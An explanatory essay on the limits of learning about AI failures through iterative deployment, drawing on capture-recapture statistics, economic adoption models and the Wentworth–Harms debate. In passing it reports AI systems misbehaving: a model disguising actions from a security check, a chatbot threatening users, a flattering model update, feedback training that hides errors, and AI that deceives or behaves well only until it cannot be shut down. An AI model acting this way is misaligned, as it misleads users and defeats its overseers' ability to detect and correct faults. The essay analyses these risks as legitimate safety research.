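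OpenAI's long-running model came closest to that last category. It disguised its actions from a security check, but it also openly described what it was doing, and OpenAI reported nothing resembling a catastrophic risk. The company probably had no legal duty to report the episode, and a competitor with a similar model would have learned of it only because OpenAI chose to publish. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could reveal some near misses. But the developers make those assessments themselves, and the public does not see the summaries.

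## What a record of corrected failures can prove

Since 2022, journalists, researchers and incident databases have compiled a long list of AI failures, and developers have corrected many of them. Supporters of iterative deployment take this history as evidence that the method works and will keep working. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the failures that nobody detected, which are missing from the list.

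### The optimistic inference

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, urged a journalist to leave his wife and threatened other users. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Sydney as a failure that seems obvious in hindsight but that testing did not catch. A year after Sydney, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, and within days Google suspended its ability to generate pictures of people. OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to individual deaths, but in four years of use by hundreds of millions of people, no failure has caused a catastrophe.

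There is also a reason to expect the good record to continue. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies usually do better by learning to recover from harm than by trying to predict it, because each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier. *AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment*, an essay from the Washington think tank AEI, applies this to AI and points out that misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025 while models became more capable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their developers' written specifications. He adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

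These measures improved over several generations of models. If developers had only been replacing one fault with another, the measures should have stalled or worsened as models became more capable. The improvement so far is some reason to expect the next generation to improve too.

### Detected failures and all failures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 failure types. The developer detects 30 of them and corrects 27. Anyone who looked up the product's history would find 30 failures, 27 of them corrected, and calculate a success rate of 90%. The true rate is 27%, because the other 70 types never entered the history. In general,

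share of all types corrected = share detected × share of detected types corrected,

which here is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The history reveals how well the developer corrects what it detects, but not how much it detects. In this example, the developer would gain little from getting better at corrections. If it fixed every failure it detected, the true rate would rise only to 30%, whereas doubling the number it detects would raise the rate to 54%.

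Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures were invisible, but this is a share of instances, not types, so it doesn't imply that developers detect about 21% of failure types. The same 79% could arise in two very different cases. Suppose that every type goes unnoticed in 79% of its instances. After 20 instances of a type, the chance that no user has reacted is 0.79^20, or less than 1%, so a developer could detect practically every type. Suppose instead that users never notice 79 of 100 equally common types and always notice the other 21. The developer could then learn of only 21 types from its users.

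*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) gives a small example of this selection. It catalogues five faults in the software that passes requests between applications and several companies' AI models. Three were "loud", meaning they set off ordinary alarms such as error messages, and engineers promptly investigated and patched or contained all three.

The other two were silent. In one, two requests from the same conversation arrived almost together, each saved its own copy of the history, and the later copy overwrote the earlier one. Part of the conversation was lost, but the system reported success every time. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were benchmarking how consistently models stayed in character, and the scores dropped when the system was busy. The other silent fault came from a public bug report, so someone had noticed it in ordinary use. Five cases cannot show how common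 silent faults are.

### What a run of fixes rules out

Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely on that view. Some people think iteration can deal with every kind of failure, and others think it works only on failures people can readily see. In the example, both sides would expect the developer to correct about nine in ten of the failures it detects, so 27 corrections out of 30 are equally likely on either view. Someone who gave the two views even odds before seeing this record should still do so afterwards, even if it included another 300 corrections.

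The record does provide strong evidence that developers can reliably fix the failures they detect in these models. If each detected failure had only a 50% chance of being fixed, the chance of fixing at least 27 of 30 would be about 4 in a million.

The two sides would expect slightly different histories. If serious hidden failures were common, some would probably surface years late through a lawsuit, a leak or an academic study. A long period without such surprises is mild evidence that serious hidden failures are few. A list of corrected failures would therefore be more informative if it included when each one began, when it was found and who found it. If outsiders had found most of them by accident after several years, detection would be poor even if the developer fixed each one within a week of its discovery.

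Nobody would overlook a catastrophe, so the lack of catastrophes does not have this selection problem. But a quiet period reveals little about rare events, as the rule of three shows, and the models keep changing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that when capability rises by ΔF, safety knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value, where d measures how badly knowledge carries over. If half of it survives a rise of one unit, an eighth survives a rise of three. If d is zero, every lesson carries over, but nobody knows what d is for real models.

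### Why falling complaints are ambiguous

The number of complaints is the number of errors multiplied by the share that users report. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors a day, users report 30% of them, and complaints then fall from 300 to 150 a day. The chatbot may now make only 500 errors a day, with users still reporting 30%. But it may also still make 1,000, with users reporting 15%, or make 1,500, with users reporting 10%. Users may report a smaller share because they are tired of complaining, because the most dissatisfied have left, or because the errors have become more convincing.

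John Wentworth described how this can happen in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. A software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback hides problems in the same way, and it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

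A developer's own tests can lose their value in a similar way. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog about a trial-and-error approach to alignment acknowledged that repeatedly using the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. A model may pass because the developer kept adjusting it until it did. To find out what a fall in complaints means, a developer needs a measure it has not used to train or choose between models, such as a yearly expert review of a random sample of answers, with the same instructions each time.

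### Estimating what nobody has found

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspections missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

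Suppose that users' reports reveal 60 failure types in a chatbot and a separate expert audit finds 50, and that 10 types appear in both lists (invented figures). The users found 10 of the auditors' 50 types, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all types, then their 60 are a fifth of the total, and

60 × 50 / 10 = 300

types exist. The two searches together found 60 + 50 − 10 = 100, which leaves about 200 unfound.

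The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten matches. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a common adjustment for small numbers, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. The adjustment gives 282 types here, with a 95% range from about 150 to 410. Even at the low end, about 50 types would still be undiscovered.

The range also assumes that the two searches are independent and that every type is equally easy to find. Suppose the chatbot has 500 failure types, but 200 are slow effects that neither users nor auditors can see in a conversation. The searches would still find 60 and 50 types with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 300. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

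Shared information has the same effect. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that in Norway, the doctor who certifies a death at work probably knows of it when the police and labour inspectors do, so a death in one register is more likely to be in the others. Similarly, a screenshot that spreads online may prompt both users and auditors to look for the same failure.

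Experience with software suggests that this bias is common. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that the method substantially underestimated faults with fewer than four inspectors, and that no version of it was accurate enough. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources to assess whether they depend on each other. For a chatbot, the third source could be automatic monitoring of conversation logs.

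The estimate can also be too high. If auditors focus on areas where users rarely complain, they will find few of the failure types that users report, and the small overlap will make the formula overestimate how many types remain unseen. The estimate also depends on how people decide whether a complaint and an audit finding describe the same type. Narrower definitions produce fewer matches and therefore a larger estimate.

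A developer with only one source can count the types of failure that appear in it exactly once. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this idea to Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them only once. They concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 more. Yet only about one word in 60 in a newly discovered play would be new. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen once divided by the total number of observations, which for Shakespeare is 14,376 divided by about 885,000.

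Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to releasing software. In an invented example, if test users run into bugs 1,000 times and 40 of the bugs appear only once, the formula gives an estimate that about 4% of later encounters will involve a bug nobody has found. What they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate was at least as high as the true share only 53% of the time.

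The larger problem for chatbots is that the formula counts only encounters that somebody records. A program can log every crash, but a user who believes a false answer leaves no record. So when a developer applies the formula to complaints, it estimates the chance that the next complaint will describe a new type of failure. That chance could be close to zero while a hundred types of failure continue unnoticed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom connected such estimates with risk assessment for deployed machine learning.

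### Wentworth's argument and the replies

Overlap between searches cannot reveal the failures that every search misses. Wentworth thinks problems like these pose the greatest danger, because people will probably survive if trial and error is enough to align AI. Anyone trying to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore generally concentrate on cases where trial and error fails. Researchers often discuss two such cases, a sudden jump in AI abilities and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive. Wentworth adds more ordinary ones, including the hidden errors on the executive's dashboard.

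People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of the generator would not lead anyone to ask this. Asking an AI for warnings is not enough either, because people may not know enough to judge them. A medieval lord who knew no chemistry, for example, could not tell a true warning about gunpowder from a false one.

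Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly damaged people's brains. He argues that no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed the harm, because it would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

Five refinery workers in New Jersey died of lead poisoning in 1924, and several scientists warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would harm the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then studied garage workers and drivers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, though it recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. People had raised the right question early, but the committee's study was too short to answer it, and the companies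 that profited from the fuel funded much of the later research.

Critics of the essay object to its division between cases where iteration works and cases where it fails. Training on human feedback removes some faults and hides others, and whether the result is safe enough depends on the balance between the two and on how hard the problem is. A defender of Wentworth could answer that companies will fix the easy faults anyway for commercial reasons, so more work of the same kind matters only if the problem is slightly too hard for them. But nobody has shown that the range of difficulty where this extra work would matter is narrow.

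Another reply is that severe harms are usually easier to see. Wentworth concedes that "dead bodies draw attention" but argues that the conditions for a disaster can develop unnoticed. His example is lead, which made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and so could make many other disasters more likely. This is possible, though Wentworth does not claim it is highly probable. The reply seems right for most severe harms, where the main problem is that the harm may be irreversible by the time people see it.

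Harms that take a long time to detect can still be corrected, as when governments eventually banned leaded petrol. The longer detection takes, the less reassuring this is. If researchers need five years to show that a chatbot makes people lonelier, the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. The finding could still improve later models, but only if they cause loneliness in a similar way.

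Researchers can also test for some hidden problems by planting them in a model. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and collaborators, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find the problem. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model much as a customer would, failed. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, but these experiments let people practise finding failures that ordinary users would never report.

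Max Harms takes a middle position in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth. Harms asks whether careful people could start with an AI of roughly human ability that mostly accepts correction and shutdown, then improve it until it does so reliably. He thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doubts that anyone can know this in advance. He roughly guesses a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the goal is. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

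A commenter on the essay replied that people who measure one thing in place of another often misjudge what they are measuring. The commenter accepted that market feedback can work, but only if a substantial share of customers can recognise the problem. Many chatbot users cannot recognise a false summary of a contract, though they can often recognise broken code.

### One critical attempt

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, argued that people must align a dangerously capable system on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to correct a failure. His argument allows for learning before that attempt, but people debating iteration often assume it doesn't.

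The first Moon landing also had to work the first time. Two months earlier, Apollo 10 had flown a lander of the same design to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. In a July 1969 simulation, a computer alarm led flight controllers to abort a landing they could have completed. They then worked out which alarms the crew could safely ignore, and let the crew continue when similar alarms went off during the real descent later that month.

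The rehearsal helped because the simulated fault resembled the real one. AI trials may resemble real failures less closely. A system that behaves well while people can still shut it down might behave differently once they can't, and no earlier trial would include that condition. Feedback on everyday chatbots also mostly concerns everyday faults. Experiments that tempt a model to deceive its developers or resist shutdown are probably better preparation than another billion ordinary conversations.

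There may also be no single critical attempt. People could hand over control to AI systems through many separate decisions, some of them reversible. They would have more chances to correct a mistake, but would find it harder to tell when they had made one they could not undo.

### Two models of learning about harm

Economists have studied whether a society unsure about a technology should adopt it quickly to learn more, or wait. Their answers depend largely on where they assume the knowledge comes from.

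In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a planner who decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. In the main version, signs of harm come only from real use. If AI is harmful and a share x of potential users adopt it, the planner learns of the harm with probability x. If no sign appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

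Suppose, using invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 28% chance of being harmful, and does damage of 4 if it is. A planner who could not learn would reject it, because the expected damage of 1.12 exceeds the benefit. But if everybody uses AI for one period, the planner finds out for certain whether it is harmful. If it is safe, which has a 72% chance, people keep using it and gain another 1, which the planner counts as 0.9 because it comes later. The expected total is 1 − 1.12 + 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.53, so releasing AI to everyone is right even though the first period alone has an expected loss.

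This calculation assumes that people can stop using AI if it turns out to be harmful. If they cannot, full release has an expected loss of about 0.23. The planner should then start with about 42% of users and expand if nothing goes wrong, though the expected gain is still tiny. Even a more optimistic planner, who put the chance of harm at 20%, would start with only about 69%. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage to a pause, and does not conclude that companies should release everything at once.

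Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's harms over time, regardless of how many people use it. Under this assumption, faster adoption doesn't help society learn sooner, and it exposes more industries that may be unable to switch back after a disaster. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster seems unlikely.

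In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using AI could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60 if AI raises economic growth by more, because in this model more productive AI also does more damage when it goes wrong. Four years without a disaster would lower the probability that one is coming only from 20% to 17%.

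Companies in this model adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may even begin in the wrong industries. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and Gans recommends more caution when adoption is irreversible.

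Newer work combines both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) points out that some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough, so a short, large release and a long, small trial could both miss them. Leaded petrol is an example. The paper recommends a cap on how quickly a company can expand, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a restricted experiment, then use the results of any experiment to decide whether to release or withdraw the product.

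*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* complicates any plan to do all the learning first. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But waiting for those gains leaves people unprotected against earlier hazards.

Hidden failures can reverse Gans's result. In the reversible example, full use is certain to reveal any harm. Suppose instead that a harmful technology has only a one in ten chance of producing a sign that the planner recognises in the first period. If the planner sees no such sign, the probability of harm falls only from 28% to 26%. The expected damage still exceeds the benefit, so the planner should stop using AI even though nothing seems to have gone wrong. The case for a fast release then disappears, because the release brings an expected loss and the planner learns too little from it to justify continuing.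 Gans notes that the argument works for a pessimistic planner only if use resolves enough of the uncertainty.

The failures that feedback tends to miss disturb different assumptions in these models:

| Failure | Assumption it disturbs |
|---|---|
| Errors that users overlook | Wider use makes signs of harm more likely to appear |
| Failures that users like | A lack of complaints is a reason for more confidence |
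| Slow effects on belief, skill and dependence | Signs of harm appear before the next decision to expand |
| Harms to non-users | Whoever decides on the release learns of the damage and takes it into account |
| Rare actions with severe consequences | Damage from early use is small enough to reverse or accept |

Releasing a product more slowly helps with only some of these failures. It gives slow effects time to appear and limits how many people a disaster can reach. But a tenant will not notice that a lease summary left out an exception just because the developer waited a year before its next release. A slower release also means fewer sessions in which a rare failure could appear while the developer is watching closely.

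### When the objection goes too far

The 70 undetected types in the first example were an assumption. If there were only three, the same history of 27 corrections would mean the developer had corrected 27 of 33 types, or 82%. Any such history leaves out undetected failures, but this does not show that there are many of them or that they are serious.

Critics can also make the objection impossible to refute by treating many complaints as proof that AI is failing and few complaints as proof that its failures are hidden. To avoid this, they have to predict what an independent search for failures would find. Some searches have supported the critics. Audits of AI scribes found errors in about a third of medical notes, and Anthropic found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more highly than average. Other searches have found less than critics feared, such as the trials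 of companion chatbots that detected little or no average effect on loneliness.

People are more likely to detect a failure if it is common, severe or easy to trace, so undetected failures should be rarer or milder on average. The 200 unfound types in the capture–recapture example might do less harm in total than the 100 that users and auditors found. This reasoning is weaker for the failures in the table, because something other than mildness keeps them hidden. A critic who expects serious harm from one of them should be able to explain why people would miss it and give some independent evidence that it exists.

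Such evidence eventually emerged about a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against the records of about 38,000 hospital stays. They reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis. Epic overhauled the tool in 2022.
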